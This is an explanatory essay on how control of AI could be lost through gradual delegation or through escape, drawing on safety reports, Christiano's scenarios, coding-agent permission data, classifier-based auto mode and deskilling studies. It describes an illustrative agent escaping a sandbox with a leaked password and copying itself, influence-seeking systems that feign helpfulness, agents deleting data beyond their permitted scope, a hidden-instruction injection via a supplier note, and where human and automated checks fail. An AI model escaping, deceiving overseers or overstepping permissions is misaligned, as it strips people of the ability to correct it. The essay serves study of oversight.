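# Losing control of AI by delegation and by escape: two accounts compared

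## What loss of control means and the two accounts of how it happens

In discussions of AI risk, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only through extreme effort or losses, if at all. Two accounts describe how this could happen. On the delegation account, people gradually hand decisions to AI systems and stop checking the results, until they can no longer take the decisions back. On the escape account, AI systems act against the will of the people running them and evade, disable or outlast human oversight.

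A freight company starts using AI agents for its customs paperwork. They do it well, so the company adds route planning, then pricing, then negotiations with carriers. Managers sign off every plan in the first year, one in twenty in the second, and none after that. The people who used to do the work retire or move on. The agents never disobey an instruction. But when the directors want to treat small customers differently in the fourth year, they discover that no employee knows how the agents set prices, and that the company would lose most of its contracts if it went a week without them.

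Elsewhere, a laboratory is testing an agent on a programming task inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent from affecting other systems. The agent finds a password that someone left in a configuration file, uses it to reach an outside server, and copies itself there. The staff end the test, but the copy keeps running on a machine they cannot identify.

The freight company can still switch its system off and has every legal right to, but it can no longer afford to. The laboratory doesn't need the copy, but has no way to switch it off. Neither case is a catastrophe, but an economy made up largely of companies in the freight company's position could be, as could a copy capable enough that nobody can ever find and stop it.

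An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or other programs. A human checkpoint, such as the managers' sign-off, is a point at which a person must look at an agent's work and can stop or change it before it takes effect. Permissions are the actions that an agent's operators have authorised, such as running code, spending money or changing records. Misalignment is a system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers or users, which does not include mistakes such as misreading a customs form. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. A longer horizon matters on both accounts because the agent can do more work between checkpoints and carry out longer plans of escape.

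### How much depends on the definition

The most widely backed definition of loss of control comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science guided by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). It covers scenarios in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition's wording, "no clear path to regaining control", left it unclear whether a possible but ruinous recovery would count. The new wording includes such cases. The freight company's predicament is a smaller version of this, so one might expect the report to discuss delegation in detail.

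In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, the subject of their section, from passive loss of control, in which broad adoption of AI undermines human control through over-reliance on it for decisions or other important functions of society. They refer readers interested in passive scenarios to a section on human autonomy, which covers them only in part. That section mostly discusses individuals' critical thinking, emotional dependence on chatbots, and automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It turns to institutions near the end, in a discussion of gaps in the evidence, noting that weaker decision-making skills could impair people's ability to oversee AI in critical sectors but calling such society-wide effects highly speculative.

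This split affects what Bengio and colleagues conclude. For active loss of control, they look for capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. In February 2026, before agents broke out of their test environments that July, they found only early signs of the capabilities. They judged that agents could not yet operate autonomously for long, although time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. These findings concern only escape. The freight company got into trouble with agents that had no harmful propensity and no more capability than the job required. A reader who takes the section to cover all loss of control will conclude that the danger lies with more capable future systems, but nothing in the section supports that conclusion for delegation.

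The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models also leans towards the escape account. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Code's definition, under which humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The freight company would arguably meet that definition. But the possible sources the Code lists are nearly all things a model does, such as misalignment, deception, self-replication, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking, and they don't include over-reliance.

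Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had a different complaint about the European wording: read literally, it takes in ordinary mishaps. A coding agent wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. OpenAI's Operator agent bought a product when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. In both cases people failed to direct a system reliably, and in both they regained control easily. To keep such events apart from disasters, the Apollo group reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and kept the 12 with enough detail to support an estimate of economic damage. They then proposed three degrees:

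- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, which is the threshold that a 2011 US government risk assessment used for a national-level cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but people can contain it. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
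- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as an event can be. The other four scenarios belong here, and all four end in human extinction.

The scheme is useful for telling a deleted database from a collapsing power grid, but much less useful for delegation. It can treat delegation as a cause of disaster but not as a disaster in itself. Stix and colleagues meant to rank scenarios by severity and by persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), but they used the same cost estimate for both, so in practice a single number decides where a scenario falls. The freight company has suffered no damage and is making money. A whole economy could also grow richer while the people in it lose their say over its direction, and a scale of economic losses would not show this until something broke. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, though they grant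 that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can name the moment when control was lost and the damage has yet to arrive.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts by defining control, which it says most writers on the subject never do. It defines being in control as being able to set goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals must be within plausible reach and not bound to come about anyway. Control in this sense need not be control *over* anything, and control over something may not be enough: a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook still goes hungry. The definition has four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set and change goals. There must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The available means must be varied enough to cope with changes in the environment, which cybernetics calls "requisite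 variety". The goals of the parts must also fit the goals of the whole. It follows that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence swamps a court, and that one must always specify who has lost control and at what level. A laboratory that has lost control of one agent, for example, may still control everything else it cares about.

This definition is easy to meet because it doesn't require the loss of control to be hard to reverse. A comatose patient meets it, and so does a racing driver whose steering column snaps. Under such a definition, the delegation account seems almost undeniable. Chin and colleagues can point to organisations that chose to use AI, including companies that take their strategic goals from AI-written plans, and to a US major general who consulted ChatGPT on leadership decisions. They argue that the potential for loss of control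 in their sense has existed for a long time. But these examples do little to show that a society could hand over its decisions and be unable to get them back.

The same definition also counts against careless versions of the delegation account, which equate dependence with loss of control. For three years the freight company set goals and reliably met them through its agents. By Chin and colleagues' standard it was in control all that time, however dependent it had become. It lost control when the directors wanted to change course and found they could not. That seems the right place to draw the line, because control depends on whether people can still change course, and the amount of work they have handed over is a poor measure of that.

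A good part of the disagreement over how likely loss of control is comes from the definitions. A definition that requires an AI to undermine its overseers, or that counts only measurable damage, excludes delegation with little need to look at the evidence. Dropping the condition of irreversibility favors delegation just as easily. The fairest comparison keeps the threshold of Bengio and colleagues, that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, and applies it to active and passive cases alike.

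### Where the two accounts come from

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the fear of dominant machines back to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863. Alan Turing later remarked that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, much as in Butler's *Erewhon*. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good raised similar concerns about "ultraintelligent machines". These early warnings mostly describe machines surpassing people and then ruling them, which is closer to escape than to delegation.

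The exception is Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described draughts-playing programs that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice and had thereby escaped his "completely effective control", although no program resisted anyone. Wiener worried that machines act faster than people can follow, and that automation takes away the operator's understanding of how a machine reaches its conclusions, so people may not know when to turn it off until it is too late. He compared this to ataxia, in which the muscles work but the patient cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have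 stopped production six months earlier.

That passage describes loss of control by delegation, sixty years early. But a few paragraphs before it, Wiener had written that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and recalled the clever Greek slaves who must often have governed their Roman masters. The slaves gained their influence by being useful, which doesn't fit easily into either account.

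The modern distinction between the two accounts owes much to *What failure looks like*, an essay that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published in March 2019. Its first half describes "going out with a whimper". Machine learning is good at goals that are easy to measure, such as lowering the number of reported crimes, and much worse at goals that are hard to measure, such as preventing crime. As automated systems take over more of the work of companies, police forces and legislatures, the measured targets drift away from what people wanted. A police force might reduce complaints by suppressing them, for example. At first people notice and patch the targets, but the patching becomes too complex for human reasoning, so machines take that over too. Countries that slow this process fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano thought people might never reach a point where they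 agree that things have gone wrong.

The second half describes "going out with a bang". Training selects whatever behaviour scores well. A system that sought influence for itself would also score well, because performing well would bring it more influence, and testing whether it seems nice only rewards seeming nice. Such systems would behave usefully and innocuously for as long as that helped them gain influence. Then, in some crisis, perhaps a war or a serious cyberattack, many would stop cooperating at once, when society could no longer recover from the failure. Christiano expected the two problems to interact, and in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP he described a case that combines them. He imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then, he said, people have no other options, and the system could also clearly stop them if they tried to reverse course.

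Later authors developed each half separately. Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave the slow version its current name, gradual disempowerment. Kasirzadeh drew a related contrast between two hypotheses about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or irreversible decline. In the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. In the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a trigger causes collapse.

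Kasirzadeh's accumulative path differs from delegation in two ways. Its smaller disruptions include disinformation, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, none of which requires anyone to hand a decision to a machine. It also ends in collapse, whereas a society that had delegated away its control might keep running smoothly for a very long time.

### Where the accounts differ

The clearest difference between delegation and escape is who transfers control. In a pure case of delegation, someone with the authority to do so approves every transfer, and the agents stay within permissions that keep growing. In an escape, the agent exceeds its permissions. Investigators can check whether it did, at least where records exist. The harder cases fall in between. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions, in which case a human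 would approve the transfer but the AI would have initiated it.

The two accounts also differ on whether the AI must be misaligned. Escape requires a system disposed to undermine control, either because its training left it misaligned or because someone told it to. Bengio and colleagues consider both possibilities, and mention people who might want to free AI systems out of emotional attachment. Delegation requires neither, since control can be lost even if agents do exactly what their users ask. However, this is true only if misalignment means conflict with the intentions of developers or users. Bengio and colleagues also allow it to mean conflict with the intentions of society as a whole, and in that sense the systems in Christiano's whimper scenario are misaligned even when they pursue their assigned targets exactly.

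The accounts also differ on whether anyone could notice in time. An escape happens on a particular day and leaves traces, such as a login or a bill for a rented server, so detection depends largely on how well the agent can hide them. Delegation happens in the open, through budgets and staffing plans, but no single step stands out as the one to refuse. Noticing may not be enough either, as with the freight company's directors, who understood their position once they wanted to change something.

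Delegation and escape can each happen quickly or slowly, although people often treat delegation as the slow route and escape as the fast one. In their literature survey, Barrett and colleagues list speed separately from the distinction between active and passive loss of control. A company whose rivals have already automated may hand over a whole department within months. Christiano thought that if AI progress were fast enough, much the same failures would occur inside a single AI laboratory instead of across the world. Escape can also be slow. The influence-seeking systems in the second half of his account might be helpful for years before they did anything an operator would object to.

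## How human checks on AI agents thin out

The freight company's managers approved every plan in the first year and none in the third. Few industries record how human checks decline like this, but the makers of coding agents do, because approval requests and users' replies pass through their software. Most of the evidence concerns Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a programmer's terminal or editor. In its manual mode, it waits for the user's approval before most edits, commands and network requests.

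On the delegation account, this checkpoint should weaken in predictable steps. Nearly every request is harmless, so the user approves out of habit and stops reading. Unread prompts are only a nuisance, so the user turns them off. The supplier sees that the prompts achieve little and turns them off by default. All of this has now happened with Claude Code, though it is harder to say whether anyone lost control in the process.

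### Why reviewers stop reading

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97%. These rates alone are little evidence of inattention, since a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were fine. A better sign is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes for whole tasks but only 3% of single actions, though they may reject a plan because they would like a different one, without having spotted any danger. Still, users evidently do push back when they have views on the question.

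Many approval prompts give users little information to judge by. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a bare command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but, if approved, runs whatever code the file contains.

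Automation bias could weaken review even when hundreds of prompts haven't worn people down. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 online workers each checked ten figures against tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers presented the figures as extracted by an AI, but had prepared them themselves and planted errors in some. Half the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure wrong, and this extra step made them flag fewer figures and accept more wrong ones. Their overall accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no real difference. People who liked AI missed more errors than sceptics did, but fewer than half the participants had taken the survey on attitudes, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at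 random.

Participants caught 82% of slips such as a wrong digit, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. Spotting a harmful command among harmless ones is probably more like applying the rules than like proofreading. Half the participants saw three correct figures first and the other half saw three wrong ones, but this made no meaningful difference to how well they checked the rest. That result counts against the simplest version of the delegation account, in which a good record makes people check less carefully, though a good record longer than three screens might still have that effect.

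*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents work faster than people can review them and repeated requests lead people to approve without thinking. Over time, reviewers may also lose the skills they need to review the work. Oversight can be saturated long before a failure gets through, so an absence of failures is not evidence that reviewers still read what they approve.

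### Turning the prompts off

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the most detailed study of how users loosen these checks. Among users with fewer than 50 prior sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval, in which the agent never stops for permission. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic had not yet introduced its automated reviewer, so no classifier checked the agent's actions in the user's place during these sessions.

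Differences between users may explain part of the rise. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day, and these heavy users may have wanted more autonomy from the beginning. The product also started everyone in manual mode, so some of them were just adjusting the settings to their taste.

Anthropic suggests that the gradual rise reflects growing trust. But software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had approved actions automatically. Some of these users knowingly took the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.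 The motive affects whether the trend can reverse, because a mistake gives users who trusted the agent a reason to resume checking but doesn't make the prompts any less tiring for users who skipped review out of fatigue.

The longest stretches of independent work grew as well. Anthropic measured the length of "turns", which run from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, and the longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. Still, the growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that people were also handing more work to models they already had.

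However, interruptions became more frequent with experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Newcomers who approve each action in advance have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run, watch it, and step in when something looks wrong. This can be better supervision, because it saves the user's attention for the moments that need it. It also leaves time to repair most mistakes, if Claude Code resembles the agents that Anthropic's customers build themselves, where only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also interprets the February data as a change in the form of oversight.

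The reading is plausible, but users also interrupt for reasons other than to correct Claude. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. Yet among customers' agents, a person appeared to be involved in 67% of actions on complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones. All of this evidence comes from one supplier's traffic, and Claude did much of the classifying. Most of it concerns software, where users can run the result to see whether it works.

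Watching an agent also requires someone to be present. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's own site, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro describes running three or four sessions at once, and starting an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. He reviewed the finished work in the morning, but nobody was there to interrupt the agent overnight. By contrast, an engineer at the software company Gusto, in the same article, goes back to verifying each call by hand when the agent can touch live infrastructure.

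### The supplier changes the default

Anthropic found that by June 2026, half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, current versions start interactive sessions in auto mode in the terminal and VS Code unless the settings specify another mode. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, has made a similar change for its new users. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give as the reason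 that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts.

The classifier works in two passes. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking. Anything it flags goes to a slower second pass, which reasons before deciding. The version Anthropic described in March sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route and sometimes asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

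To justify the new default, Anthropic published a comparison it had commissioned between auto mode and human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, since only the text had changed. The testers refused 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused.

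Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. The decline suggests fatigue, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so it compares different people at different points in a session rather than the same people as they tire. The testers had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, although commands so clearly dangerous should have been easier to catch than most. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer.

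It also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Agents took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, about as serious as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These data are more realistic, but they are weaker evidence about whether the mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode and may keep manual approval for riskier work, as the engineer at Gusto does.

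Human reviewers have done much better elsewhere. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's private messages. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and varied how much the prompt showed.

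| Study | Reviewers | Harmful requests | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 in a coding session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description only | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, with the user's instructions and a full log | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 67.5% |

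The gap is most likely because harmful requests were common in the smaller studies and Yan described them in plain language. Neither study had anyone review as many as fifty prompts. So 13.6% may well be close to what people manage when dangers are rare and prompts are unreadable, as in real coding sessions, but it is not a fixed limit on human vigilance.

### What share of bad actions a check catches

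A simple product gives a first estimate of what a checkpoint achieves:

share of bad actions caught = share reviewed × detection rate when reviewed

The share reviewed here means the share of *bad* actions that reach the reviewer. In manual mode, if every action comes up for approval, reviewers catch 1 × 0.136, or 13.6%, of bad actions. If 40% of sessions run on full auto-approval, as among Claude Code's experienced users, and bad actions fall evenly across sessions, they catch 0.6 × 0.136, or about 8%. With the 5% detection rate from late in a session, that falls to 3%. A classifier that reviewed everything and detected 89% of bad actions would catch 89%. These calculations combine figures from different groups of people, so they are only illustrations. But the share caught can never exceed the share of bad actions reviewed, which limits what spot checks can do. In its second year the freight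 company reviewed one plan in twenty, so unless its managers knew which plans to pick, they could have caught at most about 5% of the bad ones.

The two factors also affect each other. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two hypothetical guards for the same agent. One asks for approval five times and gets a careful answer each time. The other asks about everything, and by the three-hundredth request the reviewer approves a malicious action along with the rest, so more review produces a worse result. Yan's experiment is a reason to be cautious about this argument, because fewer prompts did not make people more careful. Participants who first set standing rules for what the assistant might do saw 11 prompts on average, compared with 18 for those who had to judge everything. When an overreaching action did come up, the group with standing rules approved it 67% of the time, compared with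 40% for the other group.

In auto mode, the classifier reviews only a share of the agent's actions. In the March design, it never sees edits to files inside the project folder or commands that the user's narrower rules allow. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 128 tasks where the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not, and many actions that changed something bypassed the classifier. If a fifth of all bad actions bypassed it, a classifier that caught 89% of the bad actions it reviewed would catch only 71% of the total.

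The formula also ignores that the detection rate depends on where the bad actions come from, as well as on the checker. In Anthropic's experiment, the dangerous commands were planted. An agent's own mistakes are harder to catch, because the agent proposes what looks reasonable given what it knows, and the checker often knows no more. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, measured this by running Ji and colleagues' tasks on three products and recording what each agent proposed and what its checker did. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope. The checker in Alibaba's Qwen Code, which was the same model as the agent, approved 28 of 35, and the one in OpenAI's Codex approved 78 of 84.

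The cause was mostly missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the agent's tool results. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up old experiment files, the agent set about deleting a colleague's files too, and the checker allowed it. Using stronger models as checkers did not reliably help. Writing the rule into the request cut the three checkers' miss rates on the same actions from 67–92% to 8–26%, and when the agents ran the tasks again with the rule stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so these miss rates are weak evidence about ordinary work, but they do show that a second model is a poor safeguard against a gap in the instructions that both models received.

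Judging from Anthropic's counts, people and classifiers also tend to miss the same dangerous commands. Auto mode let 116 of the planted commands through. The testers stopped 6 of those, but would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Adding one of these testers after the classifier would therefore have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943, and 110 would still have got past both.

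Some harms arise only from several actions combined, so the formula cannot count them. Hossain and colleagues give the case of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A supplier's note containing hidden instructions leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. Several steps later, the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the last request has no reason to refuse. A full log helped their volunteers but more than doubled the time each decision took. A summary of how the file came about seemed to help a little more, but with so few participants this could have been chance. Neither display did better than the other on violations that ran through several steps.

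The freight company is an extreme case of this. None of the prices its agents set was an error, so even a perfect reviewer would have approved them all. The harm came from the prices' combined effect, which left nobody able to control the business.

### Catching errors and staying able to decide

The main objection to calling any of this a loss of control is that the human check was hardly working. A tired programmer who stops one dangerous command in seven has little control to lose, and a classifier that stops nine in ten arguably gives that programmer more. This argument also fits the definition of Chin and colleagues, who define control as setting goals and reliably achieving them. Simon Willison (2026), a developer who had predicted a coding-agent security disaster for 2026, discusses Anthropic's announcement in a blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Willison accepts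 that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions constantly, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resistance to hidden instructions.

On catching errors, the objection is right about most users, whose realistic alternative to auto mode is clicking through prompts or having no check at all. Yang and colleagues' results don't overturn this, because they didn't test human reviewers on the same actions. The objection is weaker for careful users. In March, Anthropic said that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, and that it should not replace such review on high-stakes infrastructure. The classifier had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped, usually because it recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented.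 A user who reads the prompt knows whose files they meant, which is the information the checkers in Yang and colleagues' tests lacked.

But a checkpoint also keeps a person informed enough to want something different and to say so. A better classifier doesn't help with this and may make it worse, because when it blocks an action and the agent finds another route, the user may never learn what the agent was about to do. Gomes and McPeak report that at Cursor, only about 7% of chats under automated review interrupt the user even once. This is good for productivity and may catch errors just as well, but it gives the user fewer chances to find out how the agent works.

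The best evidence that people can keep the final say without really deciding comes from an October 2026 trial at Anthropic. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts study a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis, two choices were defensible, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour and honestly argue for. The analysts, who did not know about the coin flip, went along with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on those four choices alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

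None of the analysts made a mistake, since both options were defensible every time. A checker that caught every error would have approved every step, and the coin would still have settled most of the analysis. The analysts also gave poor accounts of what had happened. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Some may have been persuaded on the merits, which is how advice is supposed to work. But people who defer to good human advisers are deferring to many different ones, whereas millions of people using the same model may all lean the same way.

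This makes a more reassuring finding harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to attribute each meaningful decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to the user or to Claude. It credited users with about 70% of the decisions on what to do and only 20% of those on how to do it. That split would fit delegation working well, with people choosing the ends and leaving the means to the agent, but the classifier can only credit a decision to whoever appears to make it in the transcript. In the trial, the analysts had the final say on every choice, so a classifier might well have credited those choices to them.

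## How handed-over work becomes hard to take back

A manager who has stopped reading work before approving it can start again tomorrow, so weaker checks are not yet loss of control. On the delegation account, control is lost only if something makes it hard to start again. Rivals who delegate more may pull ahead, people may lose the skill to do or judge the work, and the organisation may rebuild itself around the AI. Any of these could keep a single company from taking the work back. A society could also lose the ability to take it back if its institutions stop needing people and therefore stop responding to them.

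### Rivals, skills and reorganisation

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make the fullest argument for the delegation account in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to companies that give it up, perhaps until the cautious ones can no longer compete. AI systems work without rest, and adding another takes computing power instead of years of training. Companies that employ people must also pay minimum wages, make social security contributions and meet safety standards, and few comparable costs apply to AI.

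If competition is the obstacle, how much a company loses by taking work back depends on what its competitors do. The freight company would lose its contracts if it alone returned to human pricing, but if every carrier did so in the same month, customers would pay somewhat more and wait somewhat longer. Competition therefore prevents reversal only if companies fail to act together. Kulveit and colleagues think this failure is likely, because the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. They also fear that countries that hold back will end up weaker than those that don't.

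The evidence that people lose skills to AI is weaker than people often assume. The best-known case comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland, which in late 2021 introduced a tool that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. The centres switched the tool on or off depending on the date. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is about a fifth of the original rate.

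The patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The association remained after adjusting for age and sex. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, changes in the mix of patients and existing trends as possible explanations. It found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skills. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, though these are too rare for that to be very reassuring.

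A Norwegian trial suggests otherwise. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without a detection tool, then with one, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
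|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among the less experienced doctors while they had the tool was statistically significant. Their rate was also higher after the tool was removed, but that difference largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. The doctors who found the fewest polyps had done few of the final examinations.

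Both results could be right. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it, and by the last phase it had been permanently removed. The Polish doctors still had the tool on other days, and knowing this may have made them search less carefully without it. The Norwegian data make it unlikely that experienced doctors declined as much as the Polish study estimated, but a smaller decline is still possible. Neither study tested whether lost skills return, though a specialist with decades of practice who has slackened over three months can presumably recover.

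The loss would last longer if people never learned the skill at all. In what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment", students and employers who expect a machine to take over a job stop paying for training, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes the machine more necessary. The Norwegian trial has some bearing on this, since the less experienced doctors did better with the tool but showed no clear benefit once it was gone. If a profession trained its newcomers only with such tools, it might not find out how well they could work alone until the tools were unavailable.

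Hardly anyone has measured how organisations rebuild themselves around AI. Kulveit and colleagues' clearest example is the law. If AI systems draft and interpret legislation, the rules may come to suit machines better than human readers, so that citizens need an AI to understand them. A parliament that then wanted human drafters back would first have to make its statute book readable. The freight company's directors faced a similar problem with their prices.

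### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human labour and thought, so one that neglected people too badly would break down. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the second reason matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. AI could end this dependence without disobeying anyone.

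The economy is the clearest example of this dependence. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of output for over a century. People earn money by working, and their spending tells companies what to produce. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink and people have less influence over what gets produced. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the first years of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. On that path, it would be easiest to change course while the economy appeared to be booming. Welfare payments or shares in AI companies could keep people comfortable afterwards, but most economic activity could still serve purposes they had no say in.

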